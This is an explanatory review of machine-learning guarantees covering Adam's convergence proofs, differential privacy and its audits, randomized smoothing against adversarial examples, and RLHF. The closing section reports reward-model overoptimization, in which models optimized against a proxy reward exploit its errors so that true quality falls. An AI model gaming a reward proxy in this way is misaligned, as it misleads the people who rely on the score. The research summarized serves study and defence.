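Reddi and colleagues proved that for every constant pair of memory parameters with $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is a problem of this kind on which Adam fails. Their proof uses longer cycles, each with one very steep slope. They also proved that Adam can still fail when the losses come in random order. In an experiment with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, the slope was 1,010 in one of every 101 rounds and $-10$ in the others, and Adam again went to the wrong end.

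### AMSGrad

Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair, AMSGrad, that divides each step by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far instead of the current one, so the effective learning rate never rises. In the three-slope problem with no memory, the largest value is $(2+\delta)^2$ from the first round on, so every step has the same divisor and $x$ moves left, as in gradient descent. Reddi and colleagues proved that AMSGrad's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses.

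The first version of the AMSGrad proof also had a gap. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, pointed out that the proof let $\beta_1$ change from round to round but replaced a factor containing its current value with a larger constant. Some of the terms multiplied by this factor could be negative, so the step was invalid for the same reason as the one in Adam's proof. They showed that a negative term appears in the second round of Reddi and colleagues' own test problem. Twelve days after Tran and Le posted their paper, Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof with an extra constant factor in the regret bound. The theorem still held, but it required a decaying $\beta_1$. *A new regret analysis for Adam-type algorithms* (2020) later showed that this condition was an artifact of the standard method of proof.

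In early experiments by Reddi and colleagues, AMSGrad reached a lower loss than Adam on a simple digit classifier and a small image network. Yet Adam apparently remains more widely used, according to Heilman and Mohanty. AMSGrad's guarantee for convex losses gave practitioners little reason to replace an algorithm that was already training their non-convex networks.

### The order of choices

The counterexamples apply to the settings engineers use. Heilman and Mohanty list the settings for four language models. BERT used $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, while GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$. The square root of 0.95 is about 0.975, so all four models satisfy the condition $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$ in the 2018 theorem, yet they all trained successfully.

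The non-convergence theorem does not contradict Adam's success in practice, because it fixes the memory parameters first and then finds a problem on which they fail, while an engineer starts with a problem and then looks for parameters that work. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which extends a 2022 paper, proves a theorem for the engineer's order. Given a fixed number of batches, $n$, and fixed limits on how fast the gradients change and how much they differ between batches, Adam converges if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1 and $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$. Convergence here means that the gradient approaches zero, which does not require a convex loss. If the batches' gradients still disagree at the solution, Adam may only get near a point where the full gradient is zero, and it gets nearer as $\beta_2$ approaches 1.

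The three-slope problem shows how both results can hold. With no memory, Adam fails on it for every positive $\delta$. By Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, Adam fails with GPT-3's settings only if $\delta$ is below about 0.0027, and with the default settings only if it is below about 0.00005. If $\delta$ is 0.1, Adam moves $x$ to the correct end with either group of settings. Someone who knows the settings can always choose a $\delta$ small enough to make Adam fail, but the two ends are then almost equally good. At the default settings, Adam's average regret on this problem is less than 0.00004 per round, while individual losses are around 1 or 2.

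Yushun Zhang and colleagues' theorem correctly predicts that smaller batches need a larger $\beta_2$, but it is less useful for choosing exact values. In one set of experiments they cite, the best $\beta_2$ for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters was 0.999 with batches of 64 and 0.95 with batches of 2,048 or more. However, the theorem's permitted distance between $\beta_2$ and 1 shrinks like $1/n^5$, where $n$ is the number of batches, so going from 10 batches to 1,000 makes it roughly ten billion times smaller. The theorem is therefore unlikely to cover 0.95 or even 0.999 in a realistic training run, though Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their threshold is tight.

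Heilman and Mohanty found gaps in a proof that Adam can diverge when $\beta_2$ is too small for the problem. The proof's example function has a break in it except at one value of its parameter, and the proof's conditions do not seem to cover every pair of Adam's memory parameters, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. They suggested a different example that should restore the result.

A non-convergence theorem from July 2026 covers every constant pair of memory parameters, including those with $\beta_1\ge\sqrt{\beta_2}$, using counterexamples whose slopes never exceed 3. It extends to AdamW, the variant most language models use, and to Muon, a newer optimizer for parameters arranged in matrices. The proof for Muon uses a matrix with only one entry that can vary, so Muon follows the sign of $m_t$ and drifts to the wrong end, as Adam does without memory. This shows that Muon has no general guarantee of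 vanishing regret, but it is little evidence of how Muon behaves on large matrices.

### Why Adam often beats gradient descent

None of these theorems explains why Adam trains language models faster than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is gradient descent on small batches, usually with a running average of the gradient like $m_t$. According to *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025), researchers used Adam mainly for quick comparisons until about 2018, because models trained with SGD tended to be more accurate on new data. But transformer language models seemed to need Adam from the start.

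One explanation for Adam's success with transformers was the noise in their gradients. In 2020 Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues found that these gradients vary from batch to batch and occasionally take extreme values, a pattern called heavy-tailed noise. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, which limits the effect of an extreme value. This helps when rare large gradients are accidents, but it makes Adam fail on the three-slope problem, where they carry the information needed to find the minimum.

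In 2023, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues tested whether heavy-tailed gradient noise explains Adam's advantage over SGD. They removed the noise by computing each gradient from all the training data, and Adam's advantage grew. Srećković and colleagues used smaller batches, which make gradients noisier, and the advantage shrank. Heavy-tailed noise may still slow SGD down, but it can't be the main reason for Adam's advantage, which is largest without noise.

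Kunstner and colleagues then proposed class imbalance as an explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD. A few words make up much of any text, while most words are rare. They found that SGD learns the rare words much more slowly than Adam does. Others pointed to the transformer architecture, whose layers differ so much that a single learning rate works poorly for them.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared these explanations in one controlled study of text, images, genomes and molecules. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for each optimizer and compared the final training losses. Their results show that class imbalance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gap. When they trained a transformer on the human genome, one letter at a time, SGD's final loss was about 11% higher than Adam's, even though the vocabulary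 has only five symbols and the four that stand for DNA bases are about equally common. They also repeated an experiment of Kunstner and colleagues on images with many rare classes. With a more modern network and a limit on the size of the gradients, the gap shrank by about 93%, though the classes were as unbalanced as before.

Adam can also outperform SGD without attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. When Chenxiang Zhang and colleagues replaced attention with a kind of convolution in a language model, SGD's disadvantage went from about 8% to about 10%. Adam isn't always better for transformers, though. SGD reached a loss about 12% lower with a vision transformer on ImageNet-21K, a large image collection. Smaller design choices did matter when they used the same images and changed ResNet-50, an older image network, step by step into something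 like ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows from transformers.

| Network | Training loss with Adam | Training loss with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 |
| With layer normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 |
| Also with smoother units (GeLU) | 6.275 | 6.306 |
| Also with separate filters for each channel | 6.071 | 6.791 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 |

*Results from Chenxiang Zhang and colleagues after one pass through ImageNet-21K. Each of the three middle rows keeps the changes above it.*

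The changes reversed the ranking of the optimizers, but the original ResNet-50 trained with SGD had the lowest loss in the table. Adam may do better on newer networks partly because designers developed those networks with Adam. The study did not test this explanation, which resembles Rahimi and Recht's argument that the surviving networks are the ones that suit gradient descent.

The most consistent pattern was that larger batches favoured Adam. Srećković and colleagues had trained a language model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens and found that SGD matched Adam with small batches but fell behind with large ones. With batches of 16 sequences, SGD even did better than Adam on a model with a billion parameters. Chenxiang Zhang and colleagues found that larger batches shifted the advantage towards Adam across all four kinds of data. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD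 varied widely, and some combinations of model and data had no crossover in the range tested. Adam did better at every batch size with a transformer trained on genome data, while SGD still did better with ResNet-50 at a batch size of 65,536.

Some of SGD's success with small batches may be due to poor settings for Adam. Srećković and colleagues kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95 throughout, although Yushun Zhang and colleagues recommend a larger value for small batches, based on their theorem. Chenxiang Zhang and colleagues set $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ equal in their main experiments, and when they tuned the two separately at very small batch sizes, Adam's performance came closer to SGD's. They concluded that no single factor consistently explains the gap, and that data, architecture and batch size interact.

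*Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (Jin, Liang and Zou, 2026) proves that an unlucky run can go worse with SGD than with Adam, assuming only that the gradient noise has bounded variance. With probability at least $1-p$, the average squared gradient over $T$ steps of Adam is at most about $1/\sqrt{pT}$. On some problems, the same average for SGD is at least about $1/(p\sqrt{T})$ with probability $p$. When $p$ is one in 10,000, the bound for SGD is 100 times the bound for Adam, ignoring constants and logarithms.

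The order of choices matters here too, because the hard problem for SGD is chosen to suit its step size, while an engineer would adjust the step size to the problem. In the theorem, Adam's advantage also comes from coping better with noise, but in the experiments on language models its lead was largest when there was little noise. The theorem may correctly describe a real advantage of Adam, but not the one engineers noticed.

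### Why the false theorem did little harm

Engineers chose Adam because it trained their networks well, so it mattered little to them when its convergence theorem turned out to be false. They also watch the training loss throughout a run. If Adam fails to converge, the loss stops falling or rises sharply, and they can change a setting or switch to another algorithm and start again, usually having wasted only computing time.

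A loss curve can show that training has stalled, but finding out whether another algorithm would have reached a lower loss takes a second run. If AMSGrad's advantage in the early experiments holds more widely, Adam's users have been getting slightly worse results without knowing it. The false proof also misled other theorists. Tran and Le found the gap involving $\beta_1$ in Kingma and Ba's original proof, in three later papers on related algorithms, and in the proof for AMSGrad.

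The same mistake could be much more serious in a system that learns while in use, because regret then measures real losses. A program that adjusted drug doses as it treated patients could harm people while it drifted towards the wrong dose. A false guarantee is also dangerous when normal use gives no sign of the failure. If a company relies on a faulty proof that its model does not reveal personal records from the training data, the loss curve will not show the error. The company may learn of it only after someone has extracted the records, and retraining the model cannot make them private again.

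## Differential privacy and randomized smoothing: guarantees that carried over to neural networks

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one record in its training data. Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. The theorems behind both hold for large neural networks and give usable numbers. By contrast, capacity bounds on generalization are vacuous for such networks, and the classical convergence proofs for gradient descent rest on an assumption that fails in practice. The privacy and smoothing theorems still apply because the system's designer adds random noise, and the proofs depend on that noise rather than on how the network works.

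### Differential privacy

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including personal information. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this risk by comparing two training runs, one with a particular record and one without it. A randomized training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible results,

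$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon=2$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 7.4, so no result can be more than 7.4 times as likely with a person's record as without it, apart from the small allowance $\delta$.

Suppose an attacker examines a finished model to find out whether it was trained on a patient's file. With $\varepsilon=2$, a test that gives a false alarm on 1% of models trained without the file can recognize at most about 7.4% of models trained with it, because the second rate can be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the first. An attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 88% sure. With $\varepsilon=8$, that factor is nearly 3,000 and the attacker can become up to 99.97% sure, so the guarantee offers little protection in the worst case. These limits hold whatever else the attacker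 knows, including every other record in the dataset.

### How DP-SGD works

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, made it practical for deep networks. Each training step has four parts:

1. The algorithm picks a batch by including each of the $N$ training examples independently with probability $q$. This is called Poisson sampling.
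2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example in the batch and clips it, which means shortening it to length $C$ if it is longer: $\bar g_i=g_i/\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)$.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divides by the expected batch size, $qN$.
4. It moves the parameters against this noisy gradient and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

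Clipping at $C=1$ shrinks the gradient $(3,4)$, which has length 5, to $(0.6,0.8)$ and leaves $(0.3,0.4)$ unchanged. Adding or removing one record can therefore move the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1, however unusual the record is.

An attacker who sees the noisy sum has to decide which of two bell curves it came from. Both have standard deviation $\sigma C$, and their centers are at most $C$ apart. If the observed value lies $x$ units of $C$ from the center without the record, in the direction of the other center, the ratio of the two curves' heights is

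$$\exp\left(\frac{2x-1}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma=4$, this ratio is 1.24 at one standard deviation and 2.6 at four. It has no upper limit, but very large values of $x$ are rare, and $\delta$ allows for them.

This argument requires only that the network has gradients, because clipping limits their length. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if the loss is non-convex, the sharpness exceeds its classical limit, and training fails to converge. There is no matching guarantee that the model learns anything useful.

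A training run has thousands of steps, and each reveals a little more. Abadi and colleagues' main theoretical advance was a better way to add up the cost, the moments accountant. The privacy loss $c$ of a step is the logarithm of the ratio above, and it is random because the noise is random. The accountant computes an upper limit on

$$\alpha(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda c}\right]$$

for many values of $\lambda$, and adds up these limits over the steps. For any chosen $\varepsilon$, the whole run then satisfies the definition with $\delta=\min_\lambda e^{\alpha(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon}$, where $\alpha$ now stands for the total.

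For 10,000 steps with $q=0.01$, $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the best earlier theorem gave $\varepsilon\approx9.34$, a nearly useless guarantee because the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 11,000. With better mathematics and no change to the algorithm, the moments accountant gave $\varepsilon\approx1.26$ for the same training run, which is a good guarantee with a factor of about 3.5.

### VaultGemma

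In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2.0$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each batch had about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence took part in only about four of the 100,000 training steps. Noise with a $\sigma$ of only 0.61 was therefore enough to meet the guarantee.

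Such large batches are typical of private training. The noise in the sum is the same whether the batch has a hundred examples or half a million, so it matters less in a larger batch. In a blog post on VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without privacy.

The guarantee protects a single sequence rather than all of a person's data. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. By a standard argument, the $\varepsilon$ for a group of records is at most the number of records times the $\varepsilon$ for one. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, this gives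 $\varepsilon=14$ and a factor of 1.2 million, which guarantees almost nothing in practice. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom.

The cost in accuracy was substantial:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
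| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

*Results from the VaultGemma Team. Google trained Gemma 3 without differential privacy.*

Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 is a newer design than the one VaultGemma is based on. Sinha and McKenna put VaultGemma's usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the share of factual statements in each model's text that a reference source supports. On scientific topics, the average was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. Some loss of factual accuracy is hard to avoid, because the algorithm treats a rare fact that appears in only one sequence the same way as a private detail that does.

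The VaultGemma Team also tested for memorization. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model showed some. The test could not rule out leaks that other prompts might reveal, but the theorem limits those too.

### Measuring the leak

A proof gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$. An audit gives a lower one, by carrying out an attack and measuring how well it works. The auditor trains many models with a planted record and many without it, then applies a test that tries to tell the two groups apart. If the test recognizes a share $\mathrm{TPR}$ of the models with the record and gives false alarms on a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ of the others, then

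$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

after an allowance for chance.

Many researchers hoped audits would show that the proofs were too pessimistic, because training with a small proved $\varepsilon$ lowers accuracy so much. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji et al., 2026) cites CIFAR-10 results in which the best private network reached only 60% accuracy at $\varepsilon\approx1$. Exceeding 80% required $\varepsilon\approx8$, and non-private networks exceed 99%. A network with a proved $\varepsilon$ of about 8 might still be private enough if its true $\varepsilon$ were far lower. But audits of DP-SGD often come within 30% of the proved value, even when the attacker sees only the final model. Audits also require less compute than they once did. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) recovers 63–84% of the theoretical $\varepsilon$ with a method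 that needs only one training run.

Modi and colleagues changed DP-SGD so that it filters out suspicious examples during training. They proved that the filter leaves the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ unchanged, and the audited $\varepsilon$ fell to almost zero with little loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that the true $\varepsilon$ may be much smaller than the proved one, or that the audits may be unable to detect the remaining leak. They also warn that their measure doesn't guarantee protection against attacks outside the test suite. A company that reported only the audited figure would be relying on nobody inventing a better attack.

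### When the code differs from the proof

Audits are more conclusive when they find too much leakage. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the published code for backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers claimed 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with $\varepsilon=0.21$, a value about 30 times lower than the state of the art. At that $\varepsilon$, any result can be at most 1.23 times as likely with a given record as without it.

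Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the standard digit images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one mislabeled image. The loss on the extra image was below a fixed threshold for 4,922 of the models trained on it and 174 of the others, a ratio of 28. Allowing for chance, the researchers concluded with near certainty that $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

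The cause was a bug. The software already divided each example's contribution by the batch size, but the developers divided by it again when they calculated how much noise to add. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, but the right amount makes the model much less accurate, so the apparent breakthrough was largely a result of the bug.

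A thousand models and about eight hours on one graphics processor would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence. Failing to expose a leak with the chosen image would have proved little because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, another image might still have exposed one.

Code also departs from the proof in how it samples data. The proof assumes Poisson sampling, which produces batches of varying size and is slow on large datasets. Developers often shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches instead, then report the $\varepsilon$ for Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016 and disclosed it. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the difference by auditing models trained with shuffling. For a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1.0, a small image network trained with batches of 100 had a measured $\varepsilon$ of at least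 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the audit gave 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. The attackers in these audits had unusual powers, such as inserting their own gradients, but differential privacy is supposed to cover such attackers by definition. Google's engineers began developing VaultGemma with equal batches, then switched to a form of Poisson sampling that pads or trims each batch to a fixed size.

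Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found a subtler mismatch in the final division. The usual proof covers the noisy sum, but the code then divides that sum by $qN$, which depends on the number of records. Removing one record from a set of five makes the noise in the result 25% larger, and an attacker can detect this change by measuring the noise across thousands of parameters. In tests of single training steps on sets of four and five images, four published methods leaked more information than their claimed guarantees allowed.

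With 60,000 records, the change in scale is tiny. For three of the four methods, the guarantee Wang and colleagues could derive was still weaker than the claimed one, but they did not demonstrate a leak at that size. The problem disappears if the divisor is the same with and without the record. VaultGemma's guarantee has this property because it compares a real record with a blank one, which keeps the number of records fixed.

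These errors are hard to find from outside because an audit can show that a program leaks without showing where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a method that also inspects the software's internals to find the faulty component. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system for learning from data on many users' devices with "externally verifiable privacy guarantees".

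### Adversarial examples and tested defences

Image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs can mislabel photographs that someone has deliberately altered, even when the changes are too small for a person to see. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. They show that a classifier can have a low average error on ordinary data and still make errors very close to almost any input.

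Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, mostly supported by tests against the attacks known at the time, and many later failed. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The following year, Anish Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of nine defences from papers accepted at one conference, and partly defeated a seventh. The original tests had shown that particular attacks failed. But an attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it, and its designers cannot test attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

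Some tested defences have held up better, and the most successful as of 2019 was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. But a user of such a network usually cannot tell whether a given answer is safe from every small change to the input or only from the ones someone has tried.

### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing, which grew out of differential privacy, replaces the tests with a proof. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues noticed that if noise can hide whether a record is in a dataset, it can also hide a small change to an image. They used inequalities from differential privacy to prove the first guarantee, but it was looser than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for normally distributed noise.

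Start with any classifier $f$, such as a neural network. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in the image, many times over, and gives the answer that $f$ gives most often. If $f$ gives that answer with probability $p>\frac12$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here a normally distributed value has probability $p$ of being less than $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above its mean. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16.

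The proof looks for the classifier that would be most harmed by a given change. Suppose the change moves the image by a distance $d$. Among all classifiers that give the right answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, the worst one divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. After the change, that classifier gives the right answer with probability

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

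where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $\Phi^{-1}$. In the example, a change of size 1 reduces this from 99% to 63%, and a change of 1.16 reduces it to 50%, where the majority could switch. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumption about $f$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone.

For a neural network, no one can compute $p$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to calculate a lower bound on $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound was too high. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, this method cannot certify a radius larger than about $3.8\sigma$. Adding more noise raises this limit but also obscures more of the image.

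The theorem also holds for a badly chosen network, but the certificates are then useless. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10 using a different measure of distance. At the smallest radius, Lécuyer and colleagues' method certified 55.7% of images correctly with a network trained on noisy images, but 10.6% with one trained only on clean images, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

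### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. No other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time. The smoothed classifier with the best result at 0.5 correctly labeled 67% of unaltered images, and certifying one image took 110 seconds.

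The biggest later improvement came from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. Diffusion models, which were developed to generate pictures by removing noise step by step, are very good at this. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. The old proof applied without changes, because the two models together count as the classifier $f$.

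Three papers from 2025 extend this work. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* trains the classifier to handle the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise, and reports new best results on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* varies the noise from image to image, whereas the 2019 theorem uses the same $\sigma$ for every image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* returns to differential privacy to account for several noisy cleaning steps in a row.

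Speed is still a problem, since certifying an image takes thousands of runs of the network. The Laplace-bridged method is nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing because it treats the network as approximately linear near each image, but this means it relies on that approximation as well as on random samples of the network's outputs.

*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. Out of a million certified images, up to about a thousand could have false certificates, though a false certificate does not mean that anyone has found the harmful change. *LipNeXt* instead offers a network with a built-in limit on how much its output can change for a given change in the input. This approach needs no random sampling and now works for networks with billions of parameters, but unlike smoothing, it requires the designer to constrain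 the network itself.

### Rounding errors

Both proofs treat the noise as a real number with infinitely many digits, but computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding noise of 0.00123 to a pixel value of 0 gives 0.00123. No noise value added to 0.5 can give that result, because the noise would have to be close to $-0.499$, where three digits allow only steps of 0.001. The rounded result can therefore reveal the original value, which the proofs assume the noise hides. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that rounding can break differential privacy in this way.

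A decade later, researchers found that floating-point rounding can break robustness certificates too. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) describes a simple classifier for which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 despite an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. It also constructs image classifiers with false certificates and gives a corrected procedure that runs almost as fast. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) finds similar errors in other certification methods and repairs some of them with interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest values each rounded number could represent. That paper mentions no real system that relied on such certificates at the time.

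The false certificates for smoothing came from classifiers built to exploit rounding. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident, so the practical risk is probably small. But the theorem is useful mainly because it covers every classifier, including one built by a hostile supplier, who could exploit rounding to get a false certificate.

### The price of a provable property

Neither guarantee depends on the data distribution. A generalization bound usually assumes that new inputs resemble the training data, but a smoothing certificate is equally valid for an image unlike anything in the training set, and DP-SGD protects unusual records as fully as typical ones. Safety engineers usually want a bound on the worst case rather than the average, and both guarantees provide one.

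These guarantees cover very little, though. On ImageNet, a radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels out of 255, or all 150,528 values in a standard image by less than one level each. A slight turn of the camera or a change in the light usually alters an image far more. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right, so a classifier that labels every picture "cat" would count as perfectly robust.

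Differential privacy's guarantee similarly covers only the effect of adding or removing a record. If a model learns from medical files that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can use that to raise a smoker's premiums. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the model would have learned the same thing without that smoker's file.

Mathematicians could state both properties exactly because each compares a system's behavior in two nearly identical situations. Differential privacy compares training with and without one record, and randomized smoothing compares predictions for an image and a slightly altered copy. Neither comparison requires a definition of harm, so a model trained with differential privacy can still give dangerous medical advice, and a certified image classifier can still guide a weapon to the wrong target. Anyone who wants to prove that an advanced AI system is safe has to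 define the unwanted outcomes first, and adding noise does not help define them.

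## Learning from human feedback: an alignment method used before it was analysed

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In one of its most popular methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers like the ones they prefer. The method does not require anyone to define good behavior.

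In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs and simulated robots in this way. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to improve summaries in 2020. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions, and that November OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF. The first careful measurements of how the method goes wrong had appeared only a month earlier, and researchers proved most of the theorems about it from 2023 on. Gan, Ren and colleagues still call the theoretical understanding of language models "disproportionately nascent" in their January 2026 survey, *Beyond the Black Box*.

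### From comparisons to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, people choose the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

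$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one answer scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$ over the new model's answers, measured in units called nats. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it also keeps the answers varied. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, while limiting how far each update moves the model.

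This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the ideal trained model gives the better answer 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so 99.995% of the time.

### Overoptimization

The reward model is only a proxy for human judgment, and a model that optimizes it too hard may exploit its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then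 optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and a simpler method called best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

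$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d=a/b$. At four times the KL of the peak, optimization has therefore undone all its own gains. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a factor of about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, where it predicted the gold score well.

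One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With $n=10$, the answer a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With $n=100$, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of $-0.34$. Results for single prompts are noisy, though. With $n=30{,}000$, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was about potholes, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's.

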